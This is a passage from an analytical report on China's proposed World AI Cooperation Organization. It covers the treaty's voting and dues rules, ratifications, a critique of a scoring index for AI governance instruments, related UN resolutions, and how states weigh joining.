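- cooperate with other international organizations.

The matching platform is the most unusual of these. If Zambia's health ministry wanted software to read chest X-rays in clinics that have no radiologist, for example, it could describe the need to WAICO, which would look for a company or laboratory in another member state to supply the software. Most members have little AI to export, so Chinese suppliers would probably answer many requests.

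Aligning rules and standards could have wider effects. The RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, names common technical standards and interoperability among WAICO's main functions. If 37 countries adopted the same test for medical software, a developer that passed it once could sell in all of them, and a developer used to another test would have to adapt. But "align" is a weak verb in a treaty and does not oblige Brazil to change its rules to match Russia's.

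### How the Council decides

WAICO's Council makes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects a Chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers.

The Council can make decisions only when at least two-thirds of the members are present. They first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. The table shows the fewest votes needed to adopt a decision with minimum attendance and no abstentions.

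| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 |

Magliveras says a decision would need 13 votes in an organization of 29, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so the Council would need 14. He also warns that a single vote could pass a decision in an organization of three. This could happen only if the other member present abstained, because under usual UN practice members who abstain do not count as voting.

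His underlying worry is still justified. The treaty takes effect once three states have ratified it, so the Council could start work with three members, two of whom could decide for the whole organization. These early members could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations and fill the senior posts. States that ratified later would inherit these rules and appointments, and would need a consensus or a two-thirds majority to change them.

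China would have less formal control in a larger Council. Votes are counted by member, and Magliveras mentions no veto or extra votes for the host. Seventeen states could in principle outvote China on where to put a training centre or whom to choose as chairperson, but they would have to consider how China might react, since it hosts the headquarters and will probably supply much of the money and technology.

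### Who pays, who may join and how to leave

Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The Council may also consider how developed a country is and what it can afford. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model.

One possible reason is that the UPU's contribution scale narrows the differences between members. Countries in its top class pay 50 units and those in the lowest ordinary class pay 1, while the least developed countries can pay half a unit. The largest contributor therefore pays at most 100 times as much as the smallest, even though China's economy is thousands of times larger than Lesotho's.

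China accounts for roughly two-thirds of the 37 states' combined economic output, so if contributions were based on national income, it would pay about that share of the budget. If China instead paid 50 units and the other 36 states averaged 5 each, its share would be 22 per cent, and the organization would look much less like a Chinese project.

The dues may be only part of WAICO's income, so they may not show everyone who funds it. The treaty also allows contributions from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, as well as "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organization's purposes. That safeguard will matter if a cloud company offers to fund a training centre while bidding for customers on the matching platform.

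Any state may apply to join, and the Council decides on applications. The treaty sets no criteria for applicants. A state that wants to leave must give at least a year's written notice and pay what it owes.

The treaty leaves much to later decisions. It does not define the Chairperson's powers, and Magliveras expects the financial regulations to set out the details of members' contributions. It is also uncertain how far Council decisions bind a member that voted against them. Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce binding rules. If it did, a majority could change the AI law of a government that joined for the training courses. The consensus rule makes this unlikely while members remain cautious.

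### Ratifications since the summer

China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China was the first country to do so. On 18 November, the Russian government published a decree accepting the treaty, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin. The decree instructs the Foreign Ministry to notify China, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026).

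Once Russia has given that notice, the treaty will have two of the three approvals it needs. The third could come from any other signatory, and a government that can approve treaties by decree could act within days. The number of other signatories that ratify in the following year or two will be more informative, because ratification commits them to paying dues.

Membership may also have grown slightly. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) refers to 38 founding members, one more than SESEC listed in August, and says the organization is still preparing to become fully operational.

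### Many institutions with none in charge

In political science, a regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions on one subject, with none above the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources. A government deciding who may own a new variety of rice could face trade rules on patents, a convention on biodiversity and a treaty under the UN's food agency, and no court had the authority to settle conflicts among the three.

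AI governance has the same structure. Serbia is a member of the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI, has signed the WAICO treaty, and hopes to join the European Union, which would require it to apply the EU's AI Act. If advice from two of these bodies conflicted, Serbia would have to decide which to follow. It could also choose the forum that suited it best on each subject.

*Contested Multilateralism* (2014), by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, describes two ways states can respond when they are dissatisfied with an existing institution. They can take the issue to another existing institution ("regime shifting") or found a new one to challenge the old one's rules or mission ("competitive regime creation"). Germany and other supporters of renewable energy took the second approach in 2009 when they helped found the International Renewable Energy Agency, partly because they thought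 the older International Energy Agency neglected wind and solar power.

A new institution can begin by challenging existing bodies and later work with them. China led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016 amid American suspicion that it would undercut the World Bank. The two banks soon financed projects together. But the Asian bank's 57 founders included Britain, Germany and Australia, and no Western power of that size has signed the WAICO treaty.

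### A map of fifteen instruments

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to compare the new organization with related initiatives by scoring 15 organizations, agreements and strategies from public documents. They finished their draft in June 2026, a month before the signing. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one works in Rio de Janeiro.

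First they recorded who may join each one. Some admit only states that share certain values, some only states in one region, and some admit everybody. They converted this into a score for breadth from 0, for a closed club, to 1. Next they scored formal structure from 0 to 5, according to how many of five elements were in place: a published charter, a secretariat, a budget, rules for voting and a defined set of members. Finally they rated how strongly each text emphasizes several principles, using 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the ratings:

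orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive score means that a text leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative score that it leans towards rights and safety.

| Instrument | Orientation | Breadth | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
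| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude from these scores that WAICO would occupy a position no established organization holds. It would be open to every state, require no shared values and put development first. The Western-led bodies are narrower and concentrate on rights and safety. UN bodies are open to all but give rights more weight, while the BRICS and African Union texts emphasize development but come from groups with restricted membership. Only China's 2023 initiative scores like WAICO on both breadth and orientation, but it is a declaration without an organization.

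They also found that none of the eight Western and like-minded instruments had closing the AI divide as a central aim, while six of the other seven did. This is their most useful result for explaining WAICO's appeal, and it does not depend on the orientation formula.

### Weaknesses of the index

The formula has three positive terms and two negative ones, so scores can run from −2 to +3. A text that emphasized all five principles as strongly as possible would get +1 and appear to favour sovereignty and development. Averaging each side before subtracting would correct this:

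(sovereignty + development + openness) / 3 − (rights + safety) / 2

This version runs from −1 to +1, and a text that emphasizes everything equally scores 0. The corrected scores are ranges because different ratings can produce the same published total. WAICO's +2.0, for example, could be 3 − 1, 2.5 − 0.5 or 2 − 0.

| Instrument | Published score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | +0.50 to +0.67 |
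| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | +0.25 to +0.50 |
| UNESCO recommendation | +1.0 | 0 to +0.33 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | −0.33 to 0 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | −0.67 to −0.50 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | −1.00 |

WAICO remains well apart from the Global Partnership and the UN bodies after the correction, so the uneven formula does not explain the main contrast. The correction also supports the paper's treatment of UNESCO's recommendation. On the published scale, the recommendation is open to all and has a positive score, which would seem to put it in the corner that the paper calls nearly empty. The paper treats +1.0 as close to the centre, and the corrected range makes that reasonable. The 2023 initiative looks less distinctive, since its range overlaps with UNESCO's.

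More fundamentally, the formula treats safety and development as opposites, and averaging cannot fix that. If WAICO opened a laboratory to test models for dangerous abilities and kept all its development programmes, its score would fall, and a reader might think it had become less interested in development.

The same people designed the scale and assigned the ratings, and they acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether others would rate the texts the same way. A half-point change in a rating would matter little for WAICO but could move an instrument near the centre of the scale to the other side. They also compared China's statements about a planned organization with negotiated legal texts. A government can say in a founding speech that everyone is welcome without specifying who approves applications, as a treaty must.

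Their choice of cases could also have produced the gap. The 15 cases don't include the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with nearly universal membership that works to close the digital divide. Guey and colleagues reply that it is a technical agency, whereas WAICO is meant to be a general body for AI governance. The treaty weakens this reply, because much of the work it gives WAICO, such as training, matching suppliers with users and aligning standards, is work that technical agencies do.

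### Testing the predictions on the 37 signatories

Guey and colleagues made three predictions that the treaty and the list of signatories now make it possible to check.

As had been expected, the organization's 37 signatories are mainly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. None belongs to the OECD, and only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. The richer of the 37, such as Brunei and Oman, owe their wealth mostly to oil and gas. Only 11 were on the UN's list of the 44 least developed countries when they signed, so three-quarters of that list had stayed out or not yet decided.

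They also correctly predicted that the WAICO treaty would set no political or values-based condition for membership. But the Council has the power to approve applications, and because the treaty sets no criteria, members could reject an applicant for political reasons without breaking any rule. The applicant would have no standard to appeal to. The Council's handling of its first controversial application will be better evidence of WAICO's openness than the treaty's wording.

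The last prediction, that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, was correct. The Partnership had 44 member countries when it merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024. Three of them (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) are among the 37 states that have signed the WAICO treaty, or 8 per cent of the signatories. A random selection of 37 of the world's states would have included about eight Partnership members.

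Guey and colleagues explain this as states choosing opposing sides, which is less convincing. The Partnership automatically includes all 38 OECD members, none of which signed the WAICO treaty. Only six of its members were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Three of these six signed the treaty, compared with about a quarter of all non-OECD states. Six countries are too few to prove much, but nothing here suggests that belonging to the Partnership keeps developing countries out of WAICO.

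Georgia is another state that signed with both sides. It signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and the WAICO treaty less than two years later. On the paper's map, the two treaties are 3.5 points apart.

All three predictions came true, but they were fairly safe. China had said from the start that membership would be open, and reports of the invited states' regions had already appeared when the predictions were made. The theory that governments on good terms with China join organizations it founds would have predicted a similar list. Belarus, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela fit that theory at least as well as they fit one about the AI divide. Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS. Seven BRICS members signed, including Iran and Indonesia, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates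 were not on the August list.

One could separate the two explanations by comparing developing countries that have similar shortages of computing power and skills but different relations with China. If closeness to China predicted which countries signed and the shortages did not, the idea that these states form a group centred on development would lose much of its support.

### The formal structure after the signing

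In June, Guey and colleagues gave WAICO 1 point out of 5 for formal structure, which tied it for last on their list with the BRICS statement and China's 2023 initiative. That score needs to be updated now that WAICO has a treaty.

| Element | In the treaty | In practice by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public charter | Yes | Signed; two of the three necessary approvals reported |
| Secretariat | Yes | Leadership unsettled in August |
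| Budget | Sources of money and a basis for dues | No amount announced |
| Voting rules | Yes | Unused until the Council meets |
| Defined membership | Yes | 37 named signatories, possibly 38 |

WAICO scores 5 points if written rules are enough. It scores 3, the same as the UN's two AI bodies, if a secretariat must have staff and a budget must have an amount. The stricter score is fairer because the scoring was meant to measure how much of an institution's machinery was in place.

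Either way, WAICO no longer belongs at the bottom of the scale, and the paper's description of it as having an ambitious purpose but almost no means of acting on it is partly out of date. But the scale measures whether institutions exist, not how much power they have. The EU AI Act scores 5 and lets regulators fine companies, but WAICO could reach the same score without being able to fine anyone.

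### A rival, a complement or a caucus

Guey and colleagues suggest that WAICO could compete with the Western-led bodies, complement the United Nations, or help developing countries to coordinate. They think the evidence best supports the third interpretation, and describe WAICO as a caucus with a headquarters.

WAICO competes with Western-led bodies for attention and prestige, since ministers have time for only so many meetings. But competitive regime creation, in Morse and Keohane's sense, involves challenging an existing institution's rules or mission, and WAICO has not yet issued any rules. Brazil follows the OECD's AI principles and did not break any of them by signing on to WAICO. The rivalry would become serious if WAICO adopted a technical standard incompatible with one that the OECD's members use, because companies and regulators would then have to choose between them.

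The treaty's wording supports the second interpretation, since it commits WAICO to the UN Charter's purposes and to convergence with UN work on AI. SESEC lists support for the UN as one of the organization's three priorities. Whether WAICO complements the UN in practice depends on its formal ties with UN bodies and on whether it avoids duplicating their programmes. UN agencies already train officials and set telecommunications standards, and a poor country's digital ministry may not have enough staff to work with all of them.

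Viewing WAICO as a caucus fits the treaty's references to building consensus and coordinating rules. Members could agree on a position in Shanghai and then support it together elsewhere. However, they may find it hard to agree on anything specific. Brazil and South Africa have independent courts and an active press, and their governments face domestic pressure over privacy and discrimination that Myanmar's does not. Developing countries already have a much larger caucus at the UN, the Group of 77, which now has more than 130 members. WAICO would add something if its smaller membership and permanent staff allowed it to prepare detailed proposals on AI that the Group of 77 could not.

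The treaty also supports a fourth interpretation, which Guey and colleagues do not discuss. WAICO could become mainly a service agency that arranges courses, finds suppliers and helps members apply for projects. The treaty lists the matching platform first among WAICO's functions, and the 2025 proposal already included linking supply with demand. A government can use such services without agreeing with China about human rights or voting with it at the United Nations. This might be a better explanation than a shared view of AI governance for why such different states signed.

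WAICO's first budget and appointments should help show whether it is a caucus or a service agency. A caucus would need lawyers, policy specialists and an office near the UN, while a service agency would need trainers, engineers and contract managers. If it awarded contracts, the suppliers' nationalities would show how far it served as an export channel for Chinese companies.

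## How proposals travel to the United Nations and regional groups

Nearly every government belongs to the UN General Assembly, so a resolution there carries much more weight than a statement from a conference in Shanghai. China took its ideas on AI to the Assembly in 2024. To win agreement, it left out some of its usual wording and accepted human rights language that is not in its forum documents.

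### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States went first, leading a resolution on AI that the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), began with 55 sponsors, and dozens more countries joined before it was adopted. According to Bloomberg (2024), China was one of them, joining at the last minute.

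China then wrote its own resolution on capacity building. Members held four rounds of consultations, according to China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The draft of 25 June had 28 sponsors, including Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and Zambia but no Western country. Within a week it had more than 140. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 1 July, with American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

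Early sponsors of the resolution were more likely than other UN members to sign the WAICO treaty. By the end of July 2026, 15 of the 28 early sponsors had signed, compared with 22 of the UN's other 165 members. Only seven of these 37 signatories had been among the 55 early sponsors of the American draft. This supports the view that WAICO mostly attracted countries that already worked closely with China. But countries that badly wanted help with AI also had a reason to sponsor the resolution early.

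Neither resolution is binding, and both cover only civilian AI. They differ mainly in what they ask governments to do.

| Subject | American-led resolution, March 2024 | Chinese-led resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for developing countries | Funding, technical help, technology transfer on agreed terms | The same, plus training courses, joint laboratories and AI centres |
| Human rights | Governments should stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Governments must respect human rights, with no request to stop using any system |
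| Testing | Find and reduce risks before deployment, and let users report flaws afterwards | No specific request |
| Business | Protect intellectual property while promoting innovation | Provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |

China borrowed a good deal of wording from the American resolution. The first numbered paragraph of each resolution contains a promise to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". China also used much of the American definition of trustworthy AI, including its reference to human rights, which left the United States little room to object to that wording.

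The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution proposed by China, keeps the aim of helping developing countries from China's 2023 initiative. It does not mention sovereignty, technological monopolies or coercive measures, and the nearest passage expresses concern about "actions inconsistent with international law". *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (Li, 2024), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, is therefore only partly right that the resolution embodies the initiative's core principles. China was evidently willing to accept human rights language when it needed the agreement of governments that care about it.

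China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that China also wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation, but describes its role in AI capacity building only as "important".

The passage on the business environment was more useful to China. On the day of the adoption, Fu criticized a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips, saying that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. Consensus texts often give each government something to quote, and American officials could have replied that this resolution calls for technology transfer only on "mutually agreed terms".

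The resolution provided no new money, and UN agencies were to help within their existing resources. The only task with a deadline was a report by the Secretary-General on the difficulties developing countries face.

### The Group of Friends

At the UN, a group of friends is an informal set of countries interested in one subject, with no treaty and no power to bind anyone. According to Lingua Sinica, Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed a group on AI capacity building in September 2024, with China and Zambia as its founders. Zambia was a good partner for reaching beyond China's usual supporters because it was one of only four countries to sponsor the early drafts of both resolutions.

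Representatives of more than 80 other countries, including the United States, France and Britain, attended the first meeting in December 2024, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. A side event in May 2025 attracted more than 70 countries, according to *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025), from CAST, China's national science association. A meeting a year later attracted more than 50 countries and international organizations combined, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). These were different kinds of meeting, and many diplomats go to a first meeting out of curiosity, so the lower numbers may not mean that interest is falling.

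Lingua Sinica also warns that in Chinese diplomacy a "friend" is generally expected to accommodate China's core interests. The warning is less convincing here, because "group of friends" is an ordinary UN expression and the American, French and British diplomats presumably did not accept that expectation by attending.

In May 2026, Fu said the group had held four open meetings and organized three workshops in China for nearly 200 participants (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026). These are probably the same three workshops the Foreign Ministry counts under its own training plan, and the first took place before the group existed. Fu also announced a workshop for Africa and the Asia-Pacific that the group would run with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

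Zambia's Mission to the UN reports that its ambassador called for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions. Such investment would cost far more than the short courses the group has organized so far.

### Chinese wording in regional groups

After the UN adopted the resolution, the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization cited it at their Tianjin summit in September 2025, but they altered its meaning. Geopolitechs' unofficial translation, *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, shows the summit's main declaration citing the resolution in support of every country's "equal right to develop and use AI". The resolution refers only to "equal opportunities", and the reference to equal rights comes from China's 2023 initiative.

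The distinction matters in arguments about export controls. A government with a right to develop AI can accuse a country that refuses to sell it chips of violating that right, but its complaint is weaker if it was promised only an opportunity. The leaders in Tianjin thus presented a Chinese phrase as having the UN's authority, although the UN had not adopted it.

They also issued a separate statement on AI, which welcomes the Group of Friends and China's capacity-building plan. The statement also reflects other members' interests by welcoming Russia's AI Journey conference and a UN resolution on AI in Central Asia. It lists nine member states but omits India, which is also a member. All nine signed the WAICO treaty in July 2026, but India did not.

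BRICS leaders adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, a few weeks before Li Qiang proposed WAICO. Like China, they wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance and more help for developing countries. But Brazil chaired BRICS that year and had its own reasons to want both, and BRICS leaders had been calling for a central UN role in world affairs long before they discussed AI. The similarity therefore points more to shared priorities than to Chinese drafting.

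China's proposals are harder to get adopted in APEC because the United States is a member and decisions require consensus. At the 2025 summit in South Korea, Xi presented WAICO as a way to make AI a "public good", according to Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit*. The leaders adopted a separate AI initiative for 2026 to 2030, which opens with innovation, productivity and competitiveness (APEC, 2025).

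China hosted APEC in 2026, and its industry minister chaired a meeting of digital and AI ministers in Chengdu on 23 July, a week after the WAICO signing. In their statement (APEC, 2026), the ministers encouraged members to share knowledge voluntarily and on "mutually acceptable terms", supported "trusted" open-source approaches, and acknowledged that members have different AI policies. They did not mention WAICO, the United Nations or public goods.

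The next day, APEC held an AI forum in Chengdu under the theme "Promoting AI Development for Good and for All" (APEC (2026)). The theme closely resembles the title of China's 2024 capacity-building plan. The Cyberspace Administration of China hosted the forum, and a host can choose a title more freely than it can word a statement that all the ministers must accept.

Before the leaders' summit in Shenzhen that November, China was seeking practical results on AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders' Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026). The texts the leaders adopted there included a statement on technology and jobs. The full Chinese version, Xinhua's *聚焦APEC丨亚太经合组织关于亚太地区新兴技术促进就业和繁荣的声明* (2026), mentions AI only in the name of the 2025 initiative and otherwise uses the phrase "digital and emerging technologies". American opposition to international AI rules may explain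 this choice, but no government has said so publicly.

### Influence or common stock

Three phrases show how differently similar wording can arise.

| Phrase | Where it appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An "equal right" to develop and use AI | China's 2023 initiative, then the 2025 Tianjin declaration | Chinese influence, at a summit China hosted |
| AI "for good" and "for all" | The 2024 Chinese-led resolution, China's capacity-building plan, the 2026 APEC forum | Mostly common stock, since a UN agency has held "AI for Good" summits since 2017 |
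| "Bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides" | The American-led resolution, then the Chinese-led one | American influence on a Chinese text |

China got more of its distinctive wording adopted in Tianjin, where the United States had no say, than at the UN or in APEC. American diplomats took part in the negotiations at both, and little of the wording remained in the final texts.

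Many other matches don't show where a government got an idea, because it could have come from almost anywhere. Natorski finds the same few ideas in AI texts from the UN, the OECD and the Bletchley summit: AI is transforming the world, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and risks.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, examined 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They sorted passages by theme and counted how often AI appeared alongside each of the other themes. Development made up 40 per cent of these links, governance 29 per cent, and criticism of hegemony or the West less than 2 per cent. They argue that China deliberately keeps its terms vague so that very different governments can agree with them and nobody looks closely at surveillance or enforcement.

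The counts are good evidence of what Chinese diplomats emphasize, but they cannot establish why. Vague wording also makes it easier for 193 governments to agree, whatever the sponsor's motives. But China's speeches do not need other governments' approval, so their lack of detail supports the argument better than the resolution's does.

### The UN's new bodies in 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for governments. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is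 doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they feared this would politicize the panel's work.

Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The meeting ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It highlights the need to protect human rights and children, and to enable developing countries to shape and govern AI as well as use it. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasized adoption and economic growth.

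China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to remain the "main channel" and invited participants to the Shanghai conference. He also defined digital sovereignty, unusually, as each country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). The 2023 initiative used sovereignty mainly to protect countries from foreign suppliers who might ignore their laws, whereas Jia used it to defend countries' freedom to buy from foreign suppliers. His definition suits China, an exporter whose customers face American pressure.

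The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese state research institute, also launched an initiative in Geneva that week, at the UN's separate AI for Good summit. Organizations around the world would use it to pool their methods of testing AI models. China has used UN meetings to make technical proposals as well as speeches.

Experts who discussed the summer's meetings at a Brookings event on 23 July disagreed about the Dialogue. Several saw it as the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract and the next steps unclear.

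### The main channel and the organization outside it

Ten days after Jia spoke in Geneva, China and 28 other states founded WAICO outside the UN. In September 2024, Wang Yi had told a meeting at the UN that countries "must establish an AI governance mechanism within the UN framework", in Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło's translation. China now had to explain how a separate organization was consistent with Wang's statement.

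China's answer is that WAICO supplements the UN. *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that Wang told Guterres in Shanghai that one of the organization's three purposes was to support the UN "in playing its primary role in the field of AI". This answer is reasonable, if incomplete, because the UN can be the main channel without being the only one, and many organizations outside the UN system cooperate with it. WAICO could also bring in money, which the 2024 resolution did not.

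China could have offered that money to a UN programme, but a separate organization gives it more influence over the agenda. In the General Assembly, China had to negotiate with the United States and European governments, and the resulting text included human rights and left out sovereignty. WAICO's members will negotiate without those governments.

Guterres gave WAICO a cautious welcome. Speaking at the opening of the Shanghai conference, he called it the "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and described China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success". He also said that human rights must be protected (United Nations, *Secretary-General*, 2026).

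In *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quotes Guterres's statement that "every nation needs a seat at the table" but omits his next sentence, in which he said that "the table has now been built" through the UN's Global Dialogue. A reader of the article could easily think that he meant WAICO.

The Foreign Ministry's account of Guterres's private meeting with Wang is warmer than the speech. It reports that Guterres "fully endorses" the propositions in Xi's address and that the UN will support WAICO. He may have said so, but only the speech comes from the UN.

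Guterres also used his visit to promote two UN projects that would support the kind of training WAICO's treaty lists among its tasks. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for the first, a UN-supported network on AI capacity building. He also promised recommendations for the second, a proposed Global Fund for AI to help developing countries.

Brazil, for example, could be paying dues to WAICO while the UN asks it to contribute to the fund. The two organizations could avoid some duplication by sharing training centres and recognizing each other's courses. Otherwise, small ministries may have to divide their attention between the two. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to push for the fund.

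Some experts at the Brookings event doubted that WAICO would achieve much. They described it as being for show and lacking clear commitments, and the treaty does leave most practical commitments to later decisions. They also said, wrongly, that few African countries had joined. Ten of the 29 founding signatories were African.

WAICO may also last longer than the UN's bodies. The General Assembly has given the scientific panel a three-year mandate and has authorized only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If members let the Dialogue lapse, WAICO would have less competition as a place for developing countries to discuss AI policy. China will take part in any decision on renewal. If it campaigned for a permanent Dialogue and paid into the Global Fund as well as WAICO, that would be stronger evidence that it wants the UN to be the main channel than another speech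 saying so.

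## How other governments have responded

By August 2026, 37 of the UN's 193 members had signed the WAICO treaty, but no EU country had. The United States has formed its own groups of AI partners while also holding direct talks with China. Many governments elsewhere want technology and investment from both sides and try not to choose between them.

### What a middle-sized state has to weigh

The benefits of joining WAICO are modest but fairly likely. A member's officials can take courses, its ministries can look for suppliers through the matching platform, and it has one vote in the Council, the same as China. Signing also earns goodwill in Beijing, which may help with an unrelated loan or trade dispute. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes an Asian diplomat as saying that China "has been making inroads" in Southeast Asia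 through capacity building.

Membership dues will probably be small. A government may worry more about relying on Chinese suppliers, about sitting alongside Belarus and Myanmar, or about how the United States will react. Suppose membership is worth b to a state, and American retaliation would cost it c and has probability p. The state gains from joining if

b > p × c

If a government values the benefit of joining a Chinese AI initiative at 2 and the loss from American retaliation at 20, joining is worthwhile as long as the chance of retaliation is below 10 per cent. Cuba has lived under an American embargo for decades, so it has little more to lose. Singapore does a great deal of business with American technology companies, so it would lose much more, and even a small risk of retaliation could outweigh a few training places.

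A state can also wait to see whether the courses are any good, since the treaty lets any state apply later. But the earliest members will write the rules of procedure and fill the senior posts. Signing without ratifying is a compromise that pleases China but doesn't yet commit the state to paying dues.

Many states join several bodies because they can combine the benefits of each. An engineer who takes a course in Shanghai can still work in an American-built data centre. Combining these benefits becomes harder if the two sides' technical standards diverge or if one side demands loyalty. Zhang (2026), who studies Chinese innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, warns that companies in countries such as Australia may eventually have to comply with two sets of standards, governance rules and software designs.

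### Founding members with ties to both sides

Governments' official reasons for joining WAICO tend to be general. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that membership reflected the country's "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Almost any government could say this about almost any technology agreement, so the other agreements a government has signed are often a better guide to its position.

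The most useful comparison is with Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips and critical minerals. The Asset's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* lists the members of Pax Silica and the China-led group, and only Kazakhstan is on both lists.

| State | Signed the WAICO treaty by August 2026 | On The Asset's list for Pax Silica |
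|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No |
| South Africa | Yes | No |
| Oman | Yes | No |
| Thailand | No | No |
| India | No | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Yes |

Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia and has tried for decades to stay on good terms with the West as well. It mines metals that chipmakers need, which makes it useful to Pax Silica, and its national supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips. President Tokayev nevertheless spoke in Shanghai the day after the WAICO signing. Kazakhstan can belong to both groups because their requirements don't conflict.

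Indonesia also deals with both China and the United States. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy 2025), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes Indonesia as preferring the United States as a security partner but having long welcomed Chinese investment. Huawei helped build the country's telephone networks and undersea cables. Indonesia is also a candidate for OECD membership, and no OECD member has signed the WAICO treaty.

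Brazil is another OECD candidate. Its Senate approved an AI bill in December 2024 that sorts systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. The WAICO treaty does not oblige Brazil to abandon that approach, so Brazil can use WAICO for training and technology while drawing on European ideas for its laws.

South Africa made AI for development a theme of its G20 presidency in 2025, so WAICO's stated aims suit its own. It also has less American goodwill to protect. The Trump administration boycotted that year's G20 summit in Johannesburg, and Trump then said he would not invite South Africa to the next one. South Africa had therefore already incurred part of c in the formula before it joined.

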